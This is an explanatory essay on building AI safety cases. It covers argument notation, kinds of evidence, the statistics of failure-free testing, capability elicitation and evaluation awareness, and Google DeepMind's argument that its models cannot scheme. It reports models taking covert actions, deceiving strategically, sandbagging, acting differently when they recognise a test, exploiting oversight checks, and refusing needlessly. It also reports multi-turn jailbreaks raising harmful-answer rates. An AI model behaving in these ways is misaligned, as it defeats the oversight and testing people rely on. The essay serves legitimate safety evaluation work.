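# Combining empirical, conceptual, mathematical and sociotechnical evidence in an AI safety case

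## What is an AI safety case, and what kinds of evidence does it need?

An AI safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A developer usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, and a reviewer examines it first. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the car industry and healthcare are among those that followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, manufacturers mostly had to follow design rules, and critics objected that a firm could do this without ever assessing the safety of the whole system.

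Much of the work on AI safety cases draws on a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The ministry's current guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), uses the same wording.

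A safety case needs to specify how and where a system will be used, because the same model may be safe behind a monitored interface for hospital staff and unsafe as a free download. The Ministry of Defence also wants the argument to be more extensive when the potential risk is greater, the system is more complex or the circumstances are less familiar. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, involves high risk, high complexity and unfamiliar circumstances.

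A safety case has four parts. A claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false. It can be as simple as "Unit testing is complete", an example from *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide by Adelard, the firm that developed a widely used notation. Evidence establishes the facts, and can be a test report, a proof or a training record. The argument explains why the evidence makes the claim true; without it, a safety case would be only a collection of evidence. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds.

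Buhl and colleagues illustrate these parts with an imaginary model. The scope is that anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The top claim, which the developer must show, is that the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give 0.1% over the deployment period as an example of acceptable risk for catastrophes that might kill thousands of people. For a one-year deployment, the second figure is ten thousand times the first. Both are illustrations, and neither group defends its number, but the gap gives an idea of how unsettled the meaning of "safe enough" is.

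### How the argument is drawn

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, the top claim goes in a rectangle. A parallelogram below it contains the strategy, which describes how smaller claims support the larger one, and the smaller claims go in rectangles below that. Each finished branch ends in a circle, which refers to an item of evidence. Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to the context in which the claim holds. An oval marked "A" is an assumption that the author leaves unproved. A hollow diamond marks a branch that the author has not developed.

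For the imaginary model above, the top rectangle would contain "poses no unacceptable risk when anyone with a free account can use it". The parallelogram would contain "argue that the model lacks the capability for serious harm". Each dangerous capability would have its own rectangle beneath the parallelogram, containing the claim that the model stays below the danger line, and each of these rectangles would have a circle under it for the evaluation report.

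Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is the other common notation, and it has the same structure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of step in such a tree. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces one claim with another, as when a developer tests a model on an exercise instead of the real crime. Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the facts at the bottom of the tree. In the cyberattack example the paper analyses, one claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline, and decomposition splits this into three smaller claims.

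Decomposing a safety claim into smaller claims can leave gaps. If a developer lists five ways in which a model could help a hacker and rules out all five, the conclusion still depends on there being no sixth. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) addresses this with a side-claim, which states explicitly that the list is complete, and with defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

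SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference document for GSN, warns that diagramming an argument in the notation does not establish that the argument is true. The Ministry of Defence says in ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* that a poorly made tree can give an unrealistic impression of rigour, and that reviewers find it harder to notice what the author left out than to check what is there. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, found an omission of this kind in the cyberattack template. Its claim that the AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why that evidence is enough.

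### The institute's list, and a longer one

AISI, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), said in August 2024 that it expected AI safety cases to rest on positive arguments, negative evidence and sociotechnical evidence. Positive arguments are reasons to believe that a safety method works.

Positive arguments can be empirical, conceptual or mathematical. An empirical argument starts from observation. For example, a developer might train a model on expert demonstrations of a laboratory-planning task and find that it still fails at the task. A conceptual argument relies on reasoning about how facts relate. If every route to a certain weapon requires that kind of planning, then a model that fails the task cannot guide anyone through every step of making the weapon. A mathematical argument uses proof or calculation to derive its conclusion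 from stated assumptions. For example, an engineer might prove that the program around a model can never open a network connection.

Negative evidence comes from searching for failures and not finding them. AISI's example is a red team, a group tasked with making a safeguard (any measure meant to prevent harm from a model) fail, that has good reason to succeed but does not. Finding no failures supports safety only to the extent that the search would have found any that existed. AISI says that trusting negative evidence requires a positive argument that the search was reliable, for instance that the red team was capable enough and had the right incentives.

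Sociotechnical evidence concerns the people, institutions and setting around the model, including who uses it, what harm could follow and how the company runs. One example would be a record showing that the staff who review flagged conversations are trained to recognise dangerous ones. Such evidence is common in older industries. The ASEMS minimum for any safety case includes evidence that people in key roles were competent and that the project had put its safety management system into practice.

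These kinds of evidence overlap because their labels describe different things. "Empirical", "conceptual" and "mathematical" describe how evidence supports a claim, "negative" describes what someone was looking for, and "sociotechnical" describes the subject. A red team's failure is empirical as well as negative, and a count of what real customers ask a model is empirical and sociotechnical.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a finer division. They reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments and sorted the evidence into seven families. The match with the institute's list is only rough:

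| Family in Lee and colleagues | What belongs to it | Nearest kind in AISI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Tests, red-team exercises, user studies | Empirical; negative where the test is a search for failures |
| Comparative | Benchmarks against people or an older system | Empirical |
| Model-based | Simulations and probability models of harm | Mathematical, with empirical or conceptual inputs |
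| Expert-derived | Structured judgement, scenario exercises, forecasts | Conceptual; sociotechnical where the subject is harm in society |
| Formal | Proofs and automated checks of a stated property | Mathematical |
| Operational and field | Logs, audit trails, approval records | Empirical and sociotechnical |
| Mechanistic | Studies of a model's internal workings | Empirical and conceptual |

Lee and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap, so formal proofs about a subsystem appear under both "mechanistic" and "formal". This is harmless as long as nobody counts each label as separate evidence. A single red-team exercise can fit two or three categories, but it has the same blind spots under each of them.

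The longer list also has no separate family for negative evidence, which it includes under testing, so reviewers lose the reminder to ask how hard anyone looked. It has no family for conceptual reasoning either, because Lee and colleagues treat most reasoning as part of the argument and not as evidence. They have a point, since the institute's sentence doesn't separate arguments from evidence. But the shorter list is probably more useful for judging a safety case, because a conceptual step can be wrong in ways that no test result will reveal, and a reviewer needs to see it as something that could fail.

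The 112 studies usually supported a conditional claim with empirical evidence, and at most a tenth tied their claims to monitoring after release. Defence engineers would consider this a weak mix of evidence. ASEMS ranks arguments based on formal proof and repeatable measurement highest, followed by statistics, independent review, and finally indirect grounds such as staff competence. AISI noted in 2024 that most frontier developers were not using formal proofs of safety, and that nobody knew whether such proofs could scale to frontier models.

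Feakins and colleagues make a more basic complaint, that AI researchers look for evidence too late. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests before release are one step among many. Frontier AI safety cases mostly rely on tests that found nothing wrong with the finished model. Lee and colleagues respond that nobody writes a large model line by line to a specification, and that its developers discover what it can do only after training it. Both points seem right. A developer can decide to limit a model's knowledge of weapons during training, and the safety case should include a record of that decision. But the record cannot replace testing the trained model, because nobody can yet predict a model's abilities from how it was trained.

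For the most advanced systems, all of this is still partly an aspiration. AISI planned to produce safety case sketches, outlines in which some of the evidence is hypothetical or still to come. Writing for the institute in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that "full and correct" safety cases are not yet possible, and they list the wording of the top claim as an open problem.

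### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

The evidence a developer needs depends on the reason it gives for expecting no harm. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four:

- An inability argument holds that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- A control argument holds that the system cannot cause the harm given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
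- A deference argument rests on the judgement of AI advisers, at least as credible as human decision-makers, that the system is safe.

They expected developers to rely on these in roughly that order as AI systems became more powerful.

In 2024, safety cases relied mainly on inability arguments. AISI wrote then that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability tests were therefore enough. They were enough because an inability argument covers every realistic setting, including one in which somebody runs the model on an unmonitored server. If the argument holds, flawed safeguards, careless staff and unexpected customers make no difference, so a developer can leave out most of the sociotechnical evidence.

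Even so, the tests were never enough on their own. In Clymer and colleagues' version, a red team first works out how someone could cause the harm with an unrestricted model. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans. The developer trains the model specifically to pass these tasks and checks that it still fails. This shows that nobody could cause the harm with the model only if the training brings out whatever ability the model has, the red team is about as inventive as real attackers, and the model does not improve much after release. To allow for improvement after release, Buhl and colleagues would add a safety margin that covers a year of progress in prompting and in the software people build around a model, plus some further training.

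An inability argument depends on the model failing the proxy tasks. Once the model passes them, or crosses the capability threshold its developer has set, the argument no longer holds for that harm, and better testing cannot restore it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends the point to control arguments about systems that might manipulate their overseers. These arguments assume that a human red team can find attacks at least as good as the system's own, which becomes hard to defend when the system is about as capable as human experts. Developers would then be left with arguments that the system is trustworthy, and Clymer and colleagues thought the most promising of these would need fundamental research advances.

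A developer whose model has crossed a threshold has to show that its safeguards work, that its staff run them properly and that people use the model roughly as expected. Capability tests still matter because the developer can use them to identify which harms to worry about, but they no longer show that the release is safe.

### An example to follow

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that knows enough biology for someone to misuse it. The developer, the model and all the numbers in this example are invented, including the numbers used later to combine its parts into one level of confidence.

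The model has passed the tests that an inability argument would need it to fail, so the developer has added safeguards. The developer's top claim is that the release causes no severe attack in its first year. Under the definition that Clymer and colleagues use for catastrophes, an attack counts as caused by the release if it would have been unlikely without the AI system's direct involvement. A real safety case would also have to define how much harm makes an attack "severe".

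The case can fail in four ways. First, the threat model, which is the developer's step-by-step account of how someone could get from the model to an attack, may miss a route to harm. Conceptual arguments and expert judgement help assess this. Second, the safeguards may have a flaw that nobody has found. Most of the evidence on this comes from tests and red teams. Third, the company may not operate the safeguards as it tested them. For example, it may switch off a filter that annoys customers. Only evidence about the organisation can rule this out. Fourth, real use may differ from the setting the developer assumed.

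Drawn as a tree, the example has the top claim in one rectangle and four rectangles below it, each containing the claim that one of these failures does not occur. The step from these four claims to the top claim needs a side-claim that there is no fifth way to fail. This side-claim doesn't need to cover theft of the model, which would let a thief run a copy without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues treat the security of a model's files as an assumption about the deployment setting, and this example can include the same assumption.

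## What can tests of the model establish?

A test of a finished model may measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how well a safeguard works. Each kind of measurement supports a different claim, so a developer can draw an unsound conclusion from a sound test. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading a safety evaluation the way a biologist reads a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support.

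### From test result to safety claim

In a capability test, the model attempts a task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure supports an inability argument only if the test brought out the model's full capability and the task is a good stand-in for the real harm. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should have to state and justify such assumptions in any safety plan that relies on evaluations.

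Developers sometimes argue instead that a new model is safe by comparing it with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document describing the model and its safety tests, points out that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This comparison saves work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one.

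Other tests measure a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. They give the model an input and check whether it does the right thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), a set of recommendations, reserves the term "safety eval" for these tests. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", where a model hides or misrepresents an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task. If the model behaves well in the test, the developer infers that it will behave well in use. This assumes that the model acts the same way in both.

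A developer tests a safeguard by switching it on, sending the model harmful requests, and counting how many get a harmful answer. If few do, the developer infers that attackers will get little harmful help from the model. This inference assumes that the test requests resemble the ones attackers will send, and that the developer runs the same safeguard after release.

Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones. A single success at a dangerous task proves that the model has the ability, and a single harmful answer proves that the safeguard can fail. Safety cases usually rely on good results, where testers found no such ability or failure, but a better test might have found one.

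### How many tests without a failure are enough?

Suppose the developer in the invented example sends its biology model 3,000 harmful requests with the safeguards on, and the model gives no usable help with any of them. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

If the failure rate is p, the model passes any one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a run without failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

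(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 3,000 tests and no failure, the upper bound is therefore about 1 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in a million requires about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/n, or about 1 in 630 for 3,000 tests.

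The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run without failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below the bound may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be safe, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguard, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The top claims of safety cases are even harder to support by testing. Buhl and colleagues' illustration limits the risk of catastrophe to one in ten million a year. A developer would need about 30 million simulated years without a catastrophe to support that limit by direct testing alone. Some mathematical methods estimate rates too low to observe, but they need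 further assumptions.

### Why the tests are rarely independent or representative

The rule of three requires the tests to be independent of one another and representative of real use. Engineers who test light bulbs can nearly meet both conditions by picking bulbs at random from the production line, but both are hard to meet when testing language models.

Testers often write a few scenarios and then vary each one many times. If a model handles one version of a request well, it will probably handle a reworded version well too, so the second test adds little evidence. In October 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, according to the system card (quoted in Willison, 2025).

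Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each scenario has m variants and the correlation between results within a scenario is ρ, then n tests are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose the 3,000 requests in the example were 30 scenarios with 100 rewordings each. With a correlation of only 0.1, they would count as about 275 independent tests, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If all the rewordings of a scenario always gave the same result, they would count as only 30 tests, and the bound would be about 10%. If no test fails, the results have no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the developer has to estimate it some other way.

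The bigger problem is that test prompts may not represent the ones the model will receive. Before release, a developer can only guess what people will ask, and attackers look for inputs that testers missed. A Cisco study illustrates how much this can matter. Its researchers sent 2,006 single harmful prompts to each of 15 models from five companies. They also ran attacks over several turns, in which the attacker could rephrase a request or build up to it gradually. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose about ninefold, from the low single digits with single prompts to nearly 25% with multi-turn attacks. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from about 18% to 73%.

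With 2,006 independent prompts, a measured failure rate of 3% has a statistical error of less than one percentage point. Moving from one turn to several changed GPT-5.4's result by more than 20 points. Testing more single prompts would have made the single-prompt rate more precise without bringing it any closer to the multi-turn rate. A developer also can't estimate the multi-turn rate by multiplying the single-prompt rate by a fixed factor, because Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better over several turns than on single prompts. These differences are too large to dismiss on the grounds that Cisco, which sells AI security products, has an interest in alarming results, or that newer models have since replaced many of those it tested.

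In its November recommendations, Anthropic also warns against testing models only with single prompts. According to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, the company describes a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, and the user's intention is clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

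Anthropic also criticizes refusal rates, which developers often use because they are easy to measure. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score but fail the people who most needed help. In biology and cybersecurity, the same question can come from a student or an attacker. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic therefore wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. For a safety case about severe attacks, unnecessary refusals matter mainly because they give the company a reason to loosen the filter it tested.

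Developers increasingly use AI judges to grade the answers, and these judges can miss failures. Business Standard gives Anthropic's example of a judge that rates a response as safe because it includes a warning, even though the response also contains harmful information. If the judge catches only a share s of the failures, the upper bound becomes 3/(s × n). A judge that misses half of them doubles the bound, so a developer needs to check the judge against human experts before reporting that there were no failures.

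OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a partial remedy for unrepresentative tests. The company takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them from the same point. If a task involves tools, another model simulates their responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses using such simulations to forecast misaligned behaviour in the company's own coding work. For ordinary use, this method is probably the closest testers can get to a random sample. It provides much weaker evidence about attackers, who may be absent from the sample, and about failures too rare to turn up in it. To look for those, OpenAI uses AI agents as a kind of red team that repeatedly changes the task to provoke bad behaviour.

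### Getting the model to show what it can do

A model can fail a capability test even when it is able to do the task, for example because the prompt is poor, it lacks a tool it needs, or it refuses. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, and under-elicitation means that this effort fell short.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test's result. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will usually fail a single attempt. Someone who can run it 50 times and recognise a correct answer has about a 92% chance of getting at least one, if the attempts are independent. Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques such as choosing the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step.

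In 2024, Anthropic published three safety case sketches for models that might be able to cause a catastrophe. As precautions, the sketches recommend that developers read the transcripts of failed tasks to make sure the model was really attempting them, use their best prompting and training methods, and where possible train the model on the test itself. They also recommend running the test on models of several sizes and looking for a sudden drop in performance as the models get larger.

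The last precaution guards against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists the possibility that this is wrong among its limitations. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how the report treats the problem. A model might underperform because it is reluctant to act dishonestly, or because a low score improves its chances of release or reduces the monitoring it faces.

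Training the model on the test, which Clymer and colleagues' inability argument already requires, helps against both under-elicitation and sandbagging. Prompting works only if the model cooperates, whereas training on correct solutions pushes the model towards producing them whether or not it would have done so before. For the most dangerous tasks, however, a developer may not have correct solutions or may not want to write them down. Trials in which people attempt a task with a model's help avoid this problem, but they are slow and raise questions about who takes part.

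### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It undermines propensity tests most, because they are valid only if the model behaves the same way in testing as in use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment that shows the difficulty. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tried to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. They taught the models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting, then tested them in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations and chosen to be unlike the training. In one, a model reads in a document that a high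 score on a chemistry test would prevent its release, and then has to take the test.

The training reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%, a factor of about 30 in both cases. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that this might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that such awareness made covert actions less common, while its absence made them more common. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. The experiment does not support using the 0.4% in a safety case as a forecast of behaviour after release.

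Anthropic did not report full results from the blackmail and murder scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it was being tested. The scenarios were so similar that Anthropic assumed the model also recognised them when it did not say so.

Newer models still show evaluation awareness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card has a section on "metagaming", the company's term for, roughly, a model's reasoning about how a task tests or scores it. GPT-6.2, which followed in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to passages of its system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's August risk report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, because its measurement methods are imperfect. Counts of how often a model mentions a test are better read as a minimum, since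 a model can recognise a test without writing this down.

In one OpenAI study, models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The test therefore made them look less safe than they were, the reverse of what one might expect when models recognise a test. Differences in what the models thought the test was about seemed to explain part of the gap. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its failure rates did not match those in real use. A ranking can help a company choose between two versions of a model, but a safety case usually needs the failure rate itself, and a developer cannot correct a measured rate without knowing whether it is too high or too low.

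A cautious developer can use the rule of three to estimate roughly how much the evidence weakens when a model recognises tests. If the model recognises a share a of the n tests and the developer disregards those results, only (1 − a) × n tests count, and the upper bound becomes 3/((1 − a) × n). If the biology model in the example recognised 80% of the 3,000 requests as tests, the bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Even this bound is optimistic if the tests that the model fails to recognise are also the easier ones. If the model recognises every test, running more of them will not help.

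In response, developers are working on more realistic tests. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. But OpenAI warns that a setting that looked real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Even when a simulation starts from a real conversation, inconsistent responses from the simulated tools can reveal that it is a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, thinks it is very difficult to learn much from tests about behaviour outside the specific settings tested (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

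### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's behaviour in a test may be misleading, a developer can also look at what happens inside the model during the test. The study of a model's internal workings is called interpretability. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that breaks the model's internal activity down into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as deception. Researchers can watch when a feature becomes active. They can also strengthen or weaken it, which is called steering, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

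The first of Anthropic's three sketches from 2024 describes how a safety case could use such evidence. All its results are hypothetical. The developer identifies features related to sabotage and sorts them by how alarming they are. During use, the session ends if a feature of high concern, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, becomes active. The developer never uses these features in training, because the model might then learn to avoid activating them without changing its behaviour.

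The sketch uses steering to address evaluation awareness. The developer runs the same test twice, telling the model once that it is in a test and once that it is talking to a real person with nobody monitoring. Each time, the developer steers a feature related to truth so that the model treats the statement as true. If the model performs no better and behaves no worse when it treats the situation as real, the developer has evidence that the ordinary test results did not depend on the model recognising the test.

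All this depends on having found the right features. To check, the developer in the sketch uses models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Some of the alarming features must become active every time such a model misbehaves, and switching them off must prevent the misbehaviour. Anthropic lists many weaknesses in this approach. The feature for harmful plans might also become active when a model writes fiction about a villain. The developer may have missed an important feature. Steering may make the model behave strangely just because it produces unusual internal activity. And models that go wrong naturally may do so differently from those trained to misbehave. Anthropic thought that none of its three sketches fully succeeded.

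Within a year, a version of the steering experiment was part of real testing. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found features related to evaluations that became active more often as training went on. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how they steered against these features, which made the model mention being tested less often.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested (main result quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). The model became more cooperative, above all, with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Results on other evaluations changed little. Anthropic concluded that the model might be somewhat more likely to assist misuse in realistic conditions than its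 ordinary tests suggested.

The 2024 sketch assumed that the two conditions would give the same result. Opus 4.6 did not fit that assumption for misuse, so a developer would have had to change the sketch's argument to use it there. Anthropic's more reassuring explanation is that the model recognises misuse partly by asking "is this a test?", and would ask the same question in real use. Mowshowitz objects that this should not be hard to check. Until somebody checks it, a careful safety case would treat the ordinary misuse results as slightly too favourable.

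The other evaluations, where steering changed little, are hard to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, steering reduced how often the model mentioned a test but had much less effect on awareness that it did not mention. The behaviour may have stayed the same because awareness made no difference to it, or because the model was still aware. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar pattern, in which steering increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with steering, Mythos Preview's rates of misaligned behaviour stayed below those of Opus 4.6 without steering. This supports the claim that Mythos Preview behaves better than its predecessor, even when researchers suppress as much evaluation awareness as they know how to, but it does not give a failure rate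 for real use.

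## What do conceptual arguments add, and how do they fail?

A conceptual argument is reasoning that links evidence to a claim or breaks a claim into parts. No test result bears on safety without one. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model solved 3 of 11 challenges that required situational awareness and 1 of 4 that required stealth. These scores bear on safety because the company has argued that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of its own.

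Running the challenges again would make the scores more precise, but it would not show whether the company is right about what scheming requires. To check that, someone has to look for counterexamples, such as a way to cause severe harm without stealth.

### The argument that a model cannot scheme harmfully

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, break the risk into three factors:

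P(harm from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes harm, if it schemes)

The risk is low if any one of these factors is low. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the reasoning and warn that actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated.

An inability argument tries to show that the first factor is close to zero. To scheme, a model has to realise that a party with opposing goals can interfere with its plans. It then has to work out that it should play along for now, evade oversight or change that party's goals, and act on that conclusion. If the model cannot do these things, it cannot scheme, so the developer does not need to know its goals.

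In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a related argument to real models. It concerns scheming that causes severe harm, and it has three premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs basic situational awareness (the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment) and stealth at the level of the best humans.
2. A model with these abilities would succeed at a set of test challenges.
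3. The model does not succeed at them.

In one situational awareness challenge, the task needs a longer answer than a setting lets the model write at once, so the model has to notice the limit and change its own settings. In one stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises any it finds. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit them.

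The argument also affects how Google DeepMind interprets other evidence. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company accepted that this could affect users but concluded that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. This is a weak basis for discounting a finding of deception, because the same report describes this approach to misalignment as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for acceptable risk under it.

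### Testing the premises

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) examined the argument as Phuong and colleagues had applied it to an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review.

The reviewers first asked whether severe harm requires top human-level stealth. Phuong and colleagues had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers responded with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm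 over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change got through ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it.

These examples weaken the premise, although not equally. Phuong and colleagues had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss falls below it. Both cases were accidents, and a model that repeatedly tried to cause harm would face investigators after its first failure. But a model may need to succeed only once, and the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can cause severe harm.

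The reviewers also pointed out that a model may not need all of the situational awareness itself, because the software around it can supply facts about the deployment through prompts, stored memory and documents. That software can also chain together steps that each look harmless, which gives the whole system some of the stealth that the model lacks.

The estimated risk depends heavily on the premise that harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model lacks stealth, 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and treats these judgements as independent. If harm requires both abilities, the probability that the model is dangerous is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If either ability is enough, the model is safe only if it lacks both, which has a probability of 90% × 90%, or 81%. That leaves a 19% chance that it is dangerous. Barrett and colleagues describe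 ways in which one ability might be enough. For example, a model without stealth might persuade employees to relax its oversight. The 1% is also optimistic because it assumes independence, and a model that underperformed on purpose would fail the tests for both abilities.

The challenges themselves provide less support than their number suggests. In nine of the eleven situational awareness challenges, the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these challenges because it is poor at using tools. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests in the original set provided meaningful support.

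They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the abilities on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks them in deployment. Phuong and colleagues had listed many of the same doubts but still expected the argument to hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues objected that they had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why it was acceptable.

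### Does the argument hold for 2026 models?

Balesni and colleagues worked through a hypothetical case that turned out to be fairly realistic. They supposed that by early 2026 a developer would have an agent able to complete tasks that take a research engineer six to eight hours, and would want to use it to produce training data for other models. The developer trains the model on half of the scheming tests, to bring out its full ability, and assesses it on the other half. The model does well on tests of scheming that is visible in its written reasoning, and shows a basic ability to disguise such reasoning. Since nobody will read all of that reasoning once the model is deployed, the developer has to give up the argument that the model is unable to scheme.

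Some real models already have at least rudimentary forms of these abilities. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of test cases before the training described in the previous section. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google's models misbehave in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the AI system running the test tries to provoke them. Scheming-related reasoning was notably more common in Gemini 3 than in Gemini 2.5. A developer can therefore no longer assume that a frontier model cannot scheme.

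The narrower claim, that models cannot scheme well enough to cause severe harm, has lasted longer. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro in its misalignment tests but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold. Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google gave no details. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company's *Frontier Safety* page dates to April 2026, still has a capability level for stealth and situational awareness, labelled "tracked", while the levels for AI research remain "critical".

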